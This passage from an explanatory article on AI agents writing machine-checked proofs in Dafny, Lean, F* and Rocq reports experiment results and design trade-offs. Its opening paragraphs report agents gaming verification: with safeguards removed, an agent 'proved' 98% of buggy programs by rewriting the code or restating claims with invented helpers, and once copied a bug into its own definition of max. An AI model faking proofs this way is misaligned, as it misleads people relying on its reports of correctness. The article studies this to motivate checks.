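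The safeguards account for much of this. Lahiri also let an agent write any Dafny method for each program and repair the method until Dafny accepted it. The agent "proved" 98% of the correct programs and 98% of the buggy ones. It had rewritten the code in most of the false proofs, and in many others it had restated the claim with invented helper functions.

Half the test programs had bugs, which makes the refutations look more reliable than they would be if bugs were rarer. If only one program in ten had a bug, the same error rates would give about 46 true refutations and 52 false ones per 1,000 programs, so more than half of the reported bugs would be false alarms. False proofs would become rarer, at under 1% of all proofs. The six false refutations still have some value, because each is an actual Python input that the description hadn't ruled out and that makes the claim fail. One was a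 negative divisor in a remainder calculation.

A missing or overly strict precondition caused most of the wrong verdicts. The strangest one came from a faulty definition instead. A buggy function returned the largest element of a list plus 1, and the agent had to check the claim that it returned the maximum. When the agent defined Python's `max` in Dafny, it copied the program's faulty loop, including the extra 1, so the proof was valid only under that wrong definition.

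The design isn't tied to one programming language, but Lahiri tested it only on Python programs, using Dafny for the proofs and CBMC, a bug-finding tool for C, as an alternative way to look for refutations. He expects the method to work with other languages and with F* and Lean, which would let an agent send each problem to whichever prover suits it, but nobody seems to have tested that yet. The method also depends heavily on the model, since GPT-5-mini "proved" 38 of the buggy programs.

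### How much the combination helps

The best argument for a combined language is that the model can keep working on a proof after automation fails. In Velvet, it is left with a Lean theorem that it can read, test and prove step by step, whereas when Z3 times out in Dafny, it has to guess at the cause.

One objection is that models have seen very little code in these languages. *Towards Neural Synthesis for SMT-Assisted Proof-Oriented Programming* (2024) presents a collection of 600,000 lines of F*, later extended to 940,000, which is small for training data. Swamy's group also tried reinforcement learning with more than a million lines of F* and Pulse, but the resulting models weren't good enough for the textbook project. A general-purpose model succeeded at that project less than a year later.

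A strong model can also learn a feature that didn't exist when it was trained. During the project, Swamy's colleague Gabriel Ebner added a way to prove that Pulse loops terminate. After seeing a few handwritten examples, the agents used it on nearly all the loops. They also found a case where the feature failed and wrote a minimal example, which helped the developers fix it. Velvet was also new, yet GPT-5.2 did better with it than in plain Lean. The 7.6% for Hoare triples shows that unfamiliarity can hurt performance, but good examples and access to the checker seem to make up for much of this.

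A second objection is that the model has to cope with two kinds of failure. An open obligation in Velvet may mean that an invariant is wrong, that automation needs a hint, or that the model should write a proof. A wrong choice wastes effort, because a false invariant cannot be proved. LeetProof uses random tests to make this choice. This worked well in the experiment, where all the obligations left open in the 18 unfinished programs were provable. But LeetProof produced no acceptable program for four problems, and Feng and colleagues attribute the slightly higher failure rate to the stricter checking of invariants.

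Automated tactics can also be unstable. A call to lean-smt runs cvc5 again whenever Lean re-checks the file, so a new solver version can break it. `grind` uses lemmas that library authors have marked for it, and an update that marks more of them can change its search, as happens with `simp`. Authors can reduce this risk with `grind?`, which suggests a replacement that names the lemmas the proof used. A `metis` line from Sledgehammer already names its lemmas and doesn't run the external provers again. There seem to be no Mariposa-style measurements for any of these tactics, so it's unclear whether they are more stable than Dafny's queries. However, an author can replace an unstable call with explicit steps, which Dafny doesn't offer.

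The strongest agents may not need the solver. The general coding agent that Kan and colleagues tested proved every lemma they gave it in ordinary Rocq, without a special proof strategy. Their system only checked its work, for instance by stopping tactics that would never finish and rejecting proofs that skipped a lemma. Feng and colleagues accept that a sufficiently powerful prover could handle every stage of their pipeline, but they argue for combining methods because a solver call or a random test costs much less than having a model write a proof.
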